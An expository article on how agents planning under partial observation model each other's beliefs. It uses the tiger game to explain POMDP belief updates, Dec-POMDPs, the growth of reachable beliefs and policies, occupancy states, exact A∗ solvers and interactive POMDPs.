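# How agents planning under partial observation model each other's beliefs, and how the set of possible beliefs grows

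## Planning with partial information, alone and in a team

In artificial intelligence, planning under partial observation means choosing actions when sensors show only part of the situation and are sometimes wrong. A robot with a perfect map of an office building may still not know which of two identical corridors it is standing in. In a team, each robot sees different things, so each must also predict the actions of partners who have information it lacks.

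Such a prediction needs some model of the partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model broadly as any function that takes in some of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goal. Decision theory offers a stricter kind of model, which assigns probabilities to what the partner has seen and believes. This kind of model grew out of a theory for one agent acting alone.

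### One agent and its belief

The standard model of a single agent that cannot see the full state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. The observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ takes the world to $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the payoff for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent knows all of this in advance, but it does not know the current state.

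An agent's history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. The history gets longer with every step, but a lone agent does not have to keep it. It can keep a belief instead, which is a probability for each state the world could be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

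The sum applies the transition function to the old belief, which gives the probability of each state before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely and less to the others. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief can replace the whole history because the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the observation depends only on the new state and that action. Once the agent has the correct probabilities for the current state, knowing its earlier actions and observations doesn't improve its predictions of the future. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic. A policy, the rule an agent uses to pick actions, can therefore depend on the belief alone.

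Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger game. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the game has two states: tiger left and tiger right. The agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. When it listens, it hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side otherwise. The agent scores −1 for listening, 10 for opening the door with the reward and −100 for opening the tiger's door. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues.

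Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the transition step leaves the belief at 0.5, and the probability of tiger left becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

A second growl from the left raises the probability to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. A growl from the right would instead have returned it to 0.5. So an agent that has heard left, right, left holds the same belief, 0.85, as an agent that has heard left once, and the same plan is best for both.

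Beliefs also make plans easy to compare. A plan's expected total reward in each state can be written as a list, called an alpha vector. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these entries, weighted by the belief, and the best plan at that belief is the one with the highest value. In the tiger game with one action remaining, and with the state where the tiger is on the left listed first, opening the right door has the vector (10, −100), opening the left door (−100, 10) and listening (−1, −1). At a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth −6.5, so listening is better. At 0.97, opening the right door is worth about 6.7, so it is better than listening. The two actions tie at 0.9.

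Longer plans work the same way. The two-step plan "listen, then open the right door if the growl comes from the left, and otherwise listen again" has the vector (7.35, −16.85). It has a higher expected value than plain listening once the believed probability that the tiger is on the left passes 0.61. When the game has no fixed end and later rewards are discounted, Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent starting from 0.5 should keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they lowered the hearing accuracy to 65%, the required margin rose to five.

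### The same doors with two agents

Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, put two agents in front of the doors. Both hear with 85% accuracy, but their errors are independent, and neither agent learns what the other heard or did. If either of them opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and both agents hear a growl that carries no information. The team receives one shared reward, which depends on both actions:

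| What the two agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the door with the treasure | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The agents do not find out what was behind an open door. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) acknowledges that ending the game once a door is open, or letting the agents see what they had found, would arguably be more natural, but the benchmark does neither. An agent whose partner has just opened a door hears an ordinary growl and cannot tell that the game has started over.

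Published versions of the game differ. Nair and colleagues also use a second payoff table, in which the team loses nothing if both agents open the right-hand door and find the tiger. *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth, 2007) keeps the payoffs above but lowers the hearing accuracy to 70% for two agents and 65% for three. Results for the tiger game are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy and payoffs used.

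The team version is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. A joint action, made up of one action for each agent, replaces the single action in the transition and reward functions. The world returns a joint observation, and each agent receives only its own part. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) uses the current definition, in which the team has a single reward function and each agent's policy maps its own observations to its next action. Nair and colleagues assume that somebody works out all the policies together beforehand, so during the game each agent knows its partner's policy but not what the partner has observed. This is a strong assumption, and methods that use it depend on it heavily.

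If the agents share every observation and action instantly and without penalty, the team can plan as if it were one agent, and the model becomes a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP). The team plans with a joint belief, which follows from pooling all the agents' actions and observations. Suppose one agent has heard two growls from the left and the other has heard two from the right. On its own, each would be 97% sure that the tiger is on the side where it heard the growls. Their joint belief gives each side a probability of 0.5, so they should go on listening.

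Roth computed the alpha vectors for a team that shares everything in this way, at 70% accuracy, and found that only three of the nine joint actions are ever best: both listen, both open left, or both open right. The payoffs explain most of this. Opening a door together has a higher payoff than one agent opening it alone, both when the tiger is behind the other door (20 against 9) and when it is behind the opened one (−50 against −101). Opening different doors always has a payoff of −100.

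### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

Without sharing, the single-agent method fails in two places, the first of which is the belief update. To apply Bayes' rule, an agent must know which action came before the observation. In a team, the observation depends on the joint action and each agent knows only its own part, so even a belief about the tiger alone depends on an assumption about the partner. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, then listens again and hears a second growl from the left. If its partner was also listening, the belief should rise to 0.97. If its partner opened a door, the tiger has moved, the growl was noise and the belief should be 0.5. If the agent thinks there is a one in five chance that its partner opened a door, regardless of the tiger's position, the belief should be about 0.90.

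Choosing an action is where the recipe fails more seriously. Take an agent at 0.97 for tiger left, at 85% accuracy and with one step to go, and suppose that its partner settled on an action in advance without regard to any growls. The expected team rewards are these:

| Partner's action | Agent opens right | Agent listens | Agent opens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens right | 17.9 | 5.7 | −100 |
| Listens | 5.7 | −2 | −97.7 |
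| Opens left | −100 | −97.7 | −47.9 |

The best action differs between rows even though the belief is the same. If the partner is going to open the left door, the agent should open it too, although it is 97% sure that the tiger is there. When more steps remain, the partner's choice also affects future reward. In Roth's example, an agent has heard two growls from the left at 70% accuracy, so its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.845. If the partner is going to listen, listening is worth 20.13 in discounted future reward and opening the right door only 8.33, because opening it alone resets the game and loses the chance to open it together.

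A sensible partner chooses its action based on what it has heard, rather than in advance. Suppose both agents in a three-step game listen twice, then open the door away from the growls if both growls came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. This is the best pair of policies for three steps, with an expected total reward of about 5.2. An agent that has heard a growl from the left twice can then calculate what its partner is likely to have heard. There is about a 70% chance that the partner also heard left twice and will open the right-hand door, a 25.5% chance that it heard one growl from each side and will listen, and a little over a 4% chance that it heard right twice and will open the left-hand door.

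The agent still has to track these figures jointly with the probabilities for the tiger. If the partner heard growls from the right twice, the agent's own growls are most likely to have misled it, and the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. An agent that treats the partner's action and the tiger's position as independent values opening the right-hand door at 9.6 and listening at −0.8. The correct values, which weigh each pairing of tiger position and partner history, are 11.1 and 3.7. Opening is the better choice either way here, but assuming independence undervalues listening by more than four points in a game where most steps lose two.

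Nair and colleagues therefore define an agent's belief over pairs, each consisting of a state and a history of observations that the partner may have received. Once the partner's policy is fixed, these pairs can serve as states, and the agent again faces an ordinary POMDP, though a larger one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point that a single agent's history holds all the available information about the hidden state, so a belief over the state is enough. With two agents, some of that information is in the partner's history, which the first agent cannot see, and the partner's next action depends on that history.

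An agent can save computation by treating its partner as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) adds such noise to the one-agent tiger game by giving each door a 10% chance of opening by itself at every turn. The noise makes no difference with one step left. Over two or three steps, the growls become less useful because the tiger may move between them, and even the best policy earns less. Because the noise rate is fixed, the agent also cannot learn from experience that its partner is unusually cautious, for example. This approach may be good enough when the partner rarely does anything important, but in the team game the partner's choice can change the reward from +20 to −100.

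The other solution is for agents to communicate. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of messages to differences in team members' beliefs, since agents that had all seen the same things would have nothing to tell each other. But sending a message usually carries some penalty, and an agent deciding whether to send one has to estimate what its partner already believes.

Anyone building such an agent must solve two separate problems. The first is how to represent the partner's belief within the agent's own. The agent might store the growls its partner could have heard, the probability its partner would assign to the tiger being on the left, or a full model of a partner that is also modelling the agent, which leads to beliefs about beliefs. The second is how many of these possibilities the agent must consider. After each agent has heard two growls, there are only a handful, but the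 number grows exponentially with time.

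## How fast the set of possible beliefs grows

Suppose an agent knows its partner's current belief exactly. Both act, and the partner then receives an observation that the agent does not see. The partner's new belief depends on the joint action and that observation, so an agent that knows the joint action must allow for one new belief per possible observation. With three possible observations at each step, that makes three beliefs after one step, nine after two and 27 after three.

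If the agent does not know what the others did, it has to repeat this for every joint action that is still possible. It does know its own action, so only the other agents' actions are in doubt. When agent $i$ estimates the belief of agent $j$, each belief on its list therefore has up to

$$|O_j| \times \prod_{k \neq i} |A_k|$$

successors. Here $|O_j|$ is the number of observations that agent $j$ can receive and $|A_k|$ is the number of actions open to agent $k$. The product leaves out agent $i$ but includes agent $j$, whose action is as hidden as anyone else's. After $t$ steps, the reachable belief set can be as large as this number raised to the power $t$.

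*Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024) gives an example with three agents, each with two actions and three observations. The other two agents' actions can combine in four ways, and each combination allows three observations, so every belief has 12 successors. An agent therefore has 1,728 possible beliefs after three steps and about 62 billion after ten. If it knows the joint action at every step, it has 59,049 after ten.

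This count assumes that the partner learns the joint action before it updates its belief. A partner that knows only its own action has to average over what the others might have done. Its new belief then depends only on its own action and observation, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 successors if the agent knows how its partner averages.

An agent with two partners also has to consider combinations of their beliefs. In the same example, with the joint action known, each partner has 27 possible beliefs after three steps, so there are 729 pairs. Asmar and Kochenderfer keep the number of possible beliefs small by having agents suggest actions to each other. An agent can then discard any belief that would have led its partner to make a different suggestion.

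All these figures are upper limits. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* points out that some histories may have zero probability under the model. More often, the true number of beliefs is smaller because different histories lead to the same belief.

### Many histories, few beliefs

Take the tiger game at 85% accuracy and suppose that both agents listen for ten steps, and that both know this. Each agent can hear $2^{10}$ = 1,024 different sequences of growls. But its belief depends only on how many more growls it has heard from the left than from the right. If that difference is $d$, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

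$$\frac{0.85^{d}}{0.85^{d} + 0.15^{d}}.$$

After ten growls, $d$ can be −10, −8 and so on up to 10, so there are only 11 possible beliefs. The 252 histories with five growls from each side all lead back to a belief of 0.5.

The two agents together have $4^{10}$ joint histories, a little over a million. Pooling their observations gives 20 growls and 21 possible joint beliefs. In *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication*, Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2009) put the number of joint histories after 100 steps at $2^{200}$, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. If the agents have only listened, those histories produce 201 joint beliefs.

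The order of the growls matters once an agent may open a door. Suppose the partner listens once, then opens a door if it heard a growl from the left and listens again if it heard one from the right. An agent that listens twice and hears left, then right, should believe with probability 0.41 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears right, then left, the probability is about 0.33. In the first case, its partner probably also heard left and opened a door, so the second growl was probably noise. If both agents had only listened, the belief would be 0.5 in either order.

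Two histories can also give an agent the same belief about the tiger but different beliefs about what its partner heard. Under the best three-step policy, an agent opens a door after two growls from the same side, and its belief about the tiger then goes back to 0.5 whichever side that was. But its partner probably heard two growls from that side as well. If the game continues and the partner's later actions depend on what it heard, the agent needs to remember which side the growls came from.

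Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan's 2009 merging rule lets an agent treat two of its histories as one, without loss, if both imply the same probability for every combination of state and partners' histories. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) calls such histories probabilistically equivalent and proves that the same action is best after both. Nair and colleagues' agents plan with these probabilities as their belief, so they make the same choice after either history.

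While both tiger agents are listening, any two histories with the same difference $d$ meet this condition, because the growls are independent of each other once the tiger's position is fixed. An agent can therefore replace its 1,024 histories with 11 without loss. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the same action may still be best after histories that fail it. Wu and colleagues use a looser condition, merging histories that lead to the same future policy.

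In the tiger game, noise keeps producing new beliefs, because another growl from the left always raises the probability that the tiger is there, but never to 1. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) studies problems without noise, in which the state and the action fix both the next state and the observation, so the agent is uncertain only about where the world started. Each reachable belief corresponds to a table with one entry per starting state. The entry records either where the world would be now if it had started there, or that the observations have ruled that start out. With $|S|$ states, each entry has $|S| + 1$ possible values, so there are at most $(1 + |S|)^{|S|}$ reachable beliefs, however long the agent goes on. If the tiger agent had perfect hearing and left the doors shut, it could hold only three beliefs, 0.5 before the first growl and 0 or 1 after it.

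A finite set can still be large, and ten states allow up to 26 billion tables. Noisy problems, by contrast, can have infinitely many reachable beliefs. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, include the one-agent tiger game, in a version that ends when a door opens, among the models where this can happen. Removing the noise helps a team even more. If both agents follow fixed policies with no randomness, the starting state determines everything that either of them will do and see, so the number of joint histories possible at any time is at most the number of states.

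### Counting policies

So far the partner's policy was given, but it also has to be chosen, and the number of possible policies grows much faster than the number of histories. A policy for the tiger game names an action for every sequence of growls the agent might have heard, including the empty sequence at the start. The agent's own past actions don't need separate entries, because the agent can work them out from its policy and the growls. A game of $h$ steps has $2^h - 1$ such sequences, each with three possible actions, which gives $3^{2^h - 1}$ policies per agent.

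| Steps | Histories that need an action | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 31 | about $6 \times 10^{14}$ | about $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

A computer can try all 4.8 million joint policies for a three-step game, but a five-step game has far too many to try. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories, which itself grows exponentially with the length of the game, so the number of policies grows double exponentially with the game's length.

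There are fewer cases to consider when agents are interchangeable. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* considers teams in which swapping two agents' actions or observations doesn't change the outcome. In one example, 12 agents each have two actions and two observations. Over two steps, each agent has eight possible policies, so there are $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, ways to assign them. If it matters only how many agents follow each policy, 50,388 cases remain. This makes large teams easier to handle but helps little with long games, because the number of policies per agent grows to 128 with three steps and 32,768 with four.

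### Why the team problem is harder than the one-agent problem

In 2002 Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved that Dec-POMDPs with a fixed number of steps are NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. The problem is to decide whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the size of the problem. For these Dec-POMDPs, the size includes the number of steps. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

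A proposed solution is a joint policy, which is a table with exponentially many entries. The question belongs to the class because a computer can check this table by following every joint history and adding up the rewards. The harder half of the proof translates a known hard puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to cover an enormous grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the game, each agent learns the position of one square and names a tile for it. The team incurs a penalty if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares. Since neither agent knows which square the other was given, each needs a fixed answer for every square on the grid. A pair of policies that never incurs a penalty therefore gives a complete solution to the puzzle.

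No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Koops (2024) explains in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* that, in practice, exact methods take double exponential time in the worst case. Accepting a policy within a fixed margin of the best does not help, because finding one is also NEXP-hard.

Asmar and Kochenderfer call the exponential growth in possible beliefs one of the primary factors behind this complexity. That growth explains why the policy table is so long, but it can't be the whole explanation for the complexity, because a team that shares everything has more histories to plan for and still has an easier problem. In the tiger game, such a team faces $4^t$ joint histories after $t$ growls each, while each agent on its own faces $2^t$. Yet the team's problem is only PSPACE-complete, the same as a lone agent's, which means that a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount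 of memory. The computer works through the tree of histories one branch at a time. It finds the best action for one joint history, keeps the value and reuses the memory for the next.

When agents don't share information, a planner can't choose the action for each history separately. Whether an agent should open the right door after two growls from the left depends on what its partner does after each of the four pairs of growls it might have heard. Each of the partner's choices also depends on what the first agent does after its other histories. The number of these interdependent choices grows with the number of histories.

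The difference shows up in running times. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) solved the ten-step tiger game in under a second for a team that shares everything, and in 271 seconds for a team that shares nothing. The sharing team also earned more, 60.5 against 15.2. When the agents could communicate only some of the time, solving the game again took less than a second and the team earned 34.7, although this intermediate problem is also NEXP-complete.

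### The occupancy state

In a team without communication, no agent has a belief that summarises the past for everyone, but a planner that works out the policies in advance can compute such a summary. Although it cannot know what the agents will observe, it can use the policies it has chosen so far to calculate the probability of every combination of state and joint history. This distribution is called the occupancy state. Oliehoek showed in 2013 that distributions of this kind are sufficient for planning, and Dibangoye and colleagues used the occupancy state in 2016 to turn the team problem into a problem for one decision-maker.

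In the tiger game, the occupancy state after both agents have listened once has eight entries:

| What the agents heard | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| First agent left, second right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| First agent right, second left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Both right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

The planner now chooses a decision rule for each agent, which specifies an action for each history the agent could have at this step. Suppose each agent's rule is to open the door away from the growl it heard. The probability is 0.7225 that both find the treasure, 0.255 that they open different doors, and 0.0225 that both find the tiger. The expected reward is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.255 × 100 − 0.0225 × 50, or about −12.2, compared with a reward of −2 for listening again.

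The decision rules also determine the next occupancy state. If $\sigma_t(s, h)$ is the probability of state $s$ and joint history $h$, and the rules assign the joint action $a$ to $h$, then

$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s', (h, a, o)\big) = O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \sigma_t(s, h).$$

This is the belief update from the one-agent case without the final division. The planner receives no observation to condition on, so it keeps every possible joint observation $o$ as a separate entry. The same occupancy state and rules always lead to the same next occupancy state. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that this holds for any number of agents, even if their rewards differ. If the agents observe something in common, as players of the card game Hanabi see each other's moves, a planner can condition on that.

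An agent's belief about the state and its partner's history is a slice of the occupancy state. If the first agent hears a growl from the left, it keeps the two rows of the table that match this observation and rescales them to add up to 1. It then assigns a probability of 0.7225 to the tiger being on the left and its partner having heard left too. Histories with identical slices can be merged without loss.

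Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that this reformulation makes alpha vectors usable again, with one entry for each pair of state and joint history, so the planner can apply what it learns at one occupancy state to others. They also explain that the growth of the occupancy state and of the number of decision rules remains a problem. After ten rounds of listening, the occupancy state has about 2.1 million entries, or 242 once lossless merging has reduced each agent to 11 histories. The number of decision rules grows even faster. After two growls, each agent has four histories and 81 possible rules, which makes 6,561 pairs of rules. After three growls, there are 43 million pairs.

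Peralez and colleagues reduce this second computational burden by choosing the rules one agent at a time. The planner chooses the first agent's rule, records in the distribution which actions that rule will produce, and then chooses the second agent's rule. For a given alpha vector, it can pick the best action for each of an agent's histories separately, without comparing whole rules. The computation per choice drops from double exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, but the number of planning steps is multiplied by the number of agents. The occupancy state can still grow exponentially with time.

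### How far exact solvers get

An exact solver has to prove that no other joint policy does better than the one it returns. The leading method applies the A∗ search algorithm to teams. It searches through partly completed policies, gives each an optimistic estimate of the value its best completion could achieve, and always extends the one with the highest estimate. The search can stop when it finds a complete policy whose value is at least as high as every remaining estimate.

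*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) changes multi-agent A∗ in two ways. Earlier versions fixed the actions of all agents for a whole step at once, which in the tiger game means 6,561 options after two growls. The paper's solver, RS-MAA∗, fixes one agent's action for one history at a time, so each choice in that game has at most three options, although the solver makes many more choices in a row. The second change is to the optimistic estimate, which RS-MAA∗ computes by assuming that the agents pool what they observed in the first few steps and then solving the shorter game that remains. Extra information can only help the team, so the estimate is never too low.

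With a limit of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory, RS-MAA∗ solved the tiger game for 12 steps, up from a previous record of six. In a problem about can-collecting robots, it reached 1,500 steps, up from 80. Merging explains most of the difference between the two problems. The number of histories left after lossless merging stays constant as the robot problem gets longer, but keeps rising in the tiger game. When Koops and colleagues switched merging off in the tiger game, the solver ran out of memory at seven steps. In a fire-fighting problem with three houses, where histories hardly merge, RS-MAA∗ got no further than six steps.

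Al-Husseini and colleagues still describe RS-MAA∗ as the state of the art in 2026. Their own solver, RS-SDA∗, extends it to teams that can communicate some of the time. Without communication and with a limit of 20 minutes per run, their published runs reach ten steps in the tiger game, six in a problem about Mars rovers and eight in a new scenario about medical evacuation at sea. None of these runs exceeds the 12 steps reached in 2023.

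In the tiger game, the best possible totals for six, nine and 12 steps are 10.38, 15.57 and 20.76, exactly two, three and four times the 5.19 that the best three-step policy earns. A team can therefore do as well as possible in these games by repeating the three-step policy and forgetting everything it heard in earlier rounds, though it took an exact search to establish this. Over 12 steps, each agent needs an action for 4,095 different histories, but it never has to remember more than two growls.

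The same pattern can be used to check solvers that handle more steps but don't prove their policies are the best. Peralez and colleagues ran a learning algorithm on the tiger game for up to 100 steps. The algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best policy if it runs for long enough, but they stopped it after an hour and kept the best of three runs. At ten steps it matches the exact value. At 40 and 100 steps it earns 67.09 and 170.91, the same as repeating the three-step policy and finishing with the best seven-step one. At 20 steps it did not find the best policy, because it earns 30.37, while playing the three-step policy five times and then the best five-step policy would earn 32.98.

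Koops deals with this lack of proof by pairing two programs. The first looks for good policies that depend only on an agent's last few observations, which stops the policy table from growing with the length of the game. The second calculates an upper bound on the value of any policy by assuming that the agents occasionally see the true state. If a policy's value is close to this bound, the policy must be nearly optimal, even in games far too long to solve exactly. According to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), the policies found this way come very close to the optimal value over long horizons on several standard problems.

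## One agent tracking another's belief in the tiger game

The occupancy state is a tool for someone who plans for the whole team, but often nobody does. When the other agent comes from a different builder or has different goals, nobody supplies its policy in advance. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, for this case. It describes the planning problem of one agent, $i$, which has its own reward function and has to predict another agent, $j$, from what it believes about $j$'s goals, senses and beliefs.

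### States that include the other agent

In an I-POMDP, agent $i$'s belief is a probability distribution over interactive states, each of which pairs a world state with a model of agent $j$. The model contains what $i$ needs to predict $j$'s next action: what $j$ has observed, how $j$ turns observations into actions, and how the world produces $j$'s observations.

Some models predict $j$'s actions without assuming that $j$ has goals. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call these models subintentional. The simplest gives each of $j$'s actions the same probability. In another, fictitious play, $j$ draws its actions from a fixed distribution that $i$ has to estimate.

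An intentional model treats $j$ as a rational planner. It consists of $j$'s current belief and $j$'s frame, which covers the rest of $j$'s planning problem: its actions, possible observations, transition, observation and reward functions, and how it adds up rewards over time. To predict $j$'s action, $i$ solves that planning problem and finds the best action at $j$'s belief. If several actions tie, $i$ treats them as equally likely. Here $i$ derives $j$'s policy from assumptions about $j$'s goals and senses, whereas Nair and colleagues' agents knew their partner's policy from the start.

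Two assumptions keep the agents separate: agent $i$ can neither directly change nor directly observe $j$'s model. So $i$ can change what $j$ believes only by changing something $j$ can observe, and can learn what $j$ believes only from the effects of $j$'s actions. Agent $i$ can still interfere with $j$'s senses. For example, if $i$ can switch off the light that $j$ sees by, the designer can model this by making the light part of the world state.

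Under these assumptions, a belief over interactive states is a sufficient statistic for everything $i$ has observed, just as a belief over world states is for a lone agent. Agent $i$ can also still use alpha vectors, each with one entry for every pair of world state and model.

### The belief update

Suppose that $i$ knows $j$'s frame and is uncertain only about the world state $s$ and $j$'s belief $b_j$. After $i$ takes action $a_i$ and observes $o_i$, its new belief is

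$$b_i'(s', b_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, b_j} b_i(s, b_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid b_j)\, T(s' \mid s, a)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a)\, \mathbf{1}\big[b_j' = \mathrm{update}(b_j, a_j, o_j)\big].$$

Here $a$ is the joint action $(a_i, a_j)$, and $\propto$ means that $i$ divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

The calculation starts from each pair that $i$ previously considered possible. The factor $\Pr(a_j \mid b_j)$ is the probability that $j$ takes action $a_j$, which $i$ finds by solving $j$'s planning problem. Given both actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $O_j$ gives the probability of each observation $j$ might receive there. For each of these observations, $i$ carries out $j$'s belief update. The last factor is 1 if that update produces $b_j'$ and 0 otherwise, so each outcome adds its probability only to the pair it leads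 to. These steps predict the new pairs, and the remaining factor, $O_i(o_i \mid s', a)$, corrects the prediction by giving more weight to outcomes that make $i$'s own observation likely.

Agent $i$ therefore uses its own understanding of the world to predict what $j$ hears, but uses $j$'s understanding, which may be less accurate, to predict what $j$ concludes.

### Two rounds of listening

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version of the tiger game, each agent has the payoffs of the one-agent game (−1 for listening, 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger) whatever the other agent does, rather than a shared team payoff. Opening a door still moves the tiger to a random door. A listening agent hears a growl that indicates the tiger's location, after any move, with 85% accuracy. It may also hear a door creak. If the other agent opened a door, the listener hears a creak from that side with probability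 0.9. If the other agent listened, the listener hears silence with probability 0.9, a creak from the left with probability 0.05, and a creak from the right with probability 0.05.

At the start, $i$ assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left and knows that $j$ does too. Opening a door has an expected reward of −45, so $i$ predicts that $j$ will listen. If $j$ hears a growl from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left will rise to 0.85, and if it hears one from the right, that belief will fall to 0.15. Agent $i$ listens too. Before accounting for its own observation, $i$ assigns probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the tiger being on the left and $j$'s belief being 0.85. It assigns probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the tiger being on the right and $j$'s belief being 0.85, where 0.15 is the probability that $j$ mishears.

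Then $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak. It multiplies the weights for tiger left by 0.85 × 0.9 and those for tiger right by 0.15 × 0.9, and rescales:

| Tiger | $j$'s belief in tiger left | Weight after both listen | Weight after $i$ hears left and no creak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

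Agent $i$ is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. The two rows in which $j$ is at 0.85 add up to 74.5%, so $i$ is 74.5% sure that $j$ also thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left. The four probabilities are the same as those in the slice of the occupancy state for an agent that has heard one growl from the left.

The silence did not affect $i$'s belief, because the factor of 0.9 is in every row. A creak would not have affected it either, because $i$ was certain that $j$ would listen and would have attributed the creak to faulty hearing. An agent that assigns zero probability to one of its partner's actions cannot learn from any evidence that the partner took it.

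In the second round, $i$ again predicts that $j$ will listen, since $j$'s belief is 0.85 or 0.15 and $j$ would need to be at least 90% sure to open a door even on the last step. How $j$ interprets the next growl depends on its assumptions about $i$. In this example, $j$ does not model $i$ and treats it as noise that opens each door with a 10% chance per turn. If $j$'s belief is 0.85, it therefore allows for a 20% chance that the tiger has been placed again at random, which lowers its belief to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78 before it accounts for the new growl. A second growl from the left then raises it to 0.95.

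If $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak for the second time, its belief has eight entries:

| What $j$ heard | $j$'s belief in tiger left | Weight with tiger left | Weight with tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.95 | 0.7007 | 0.0007 |
| Left, right | 0.38 | 0.1236 | 0.0039 |
| Right, left | 0.62 | 0.1236 | 0.0039 |
| Right, right | 0.05 | 0.0218 | 0.0218 |

Because $j$ thinks the tiger may have moved between the growls, it trusts the later one more, so hearing one growl from each side does not return its belief to 0.5.

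With one step left, $i$ predicts that $j$ will open the right-hand door with probability 0.70, listen with probability 0.255 and open the left-hand door with probability 0.044. With two steps left, all four versions of $j$ would listen. For a $j$ that puts probability 0.95 on the tiger being on the left, listening first and opening the right-hand door only if the next growl also comes from the left is worth about 4.0, while opening that door immediately and then listening is worth about 3.8. So $i$ also has to know how far ahead $j$ is planning, and the example assumes that it does.

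### What the prediction is worth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with one that treats $j$ as fixed noise, assuming $j$ opens each door 10% of the time. At the start of the comparison, $i$ considers every value of $j$'s belief from 0 to 1 equally likely.

With one step left, both agents expect the same reward. In this version of the game, $j$'s action affects $i$'s payoff only because it can move the tiger, which no longer matters after the last step.

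The 10% figure is itself a prediction from an intentional model. With one step left, $j$ opens a door only if its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9. If all beliefs are equally likely, $j$ has a 10% chance of opening each door.

With two steps left, the I-POMDP agent does better, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi attribute the gain to its knowledge of how many steps $j$ has left. An agent with two steps left can listen first, so it should open a door on the first step only if it is at least about 95.5% sure where the tiger is. The chance that $j$ opens a door is then 9% on the first step and 20% on the last. The noise model uses 20% throughout, so it overestimates how likely $j$ is to make the growls $i$ has already heard worthless.

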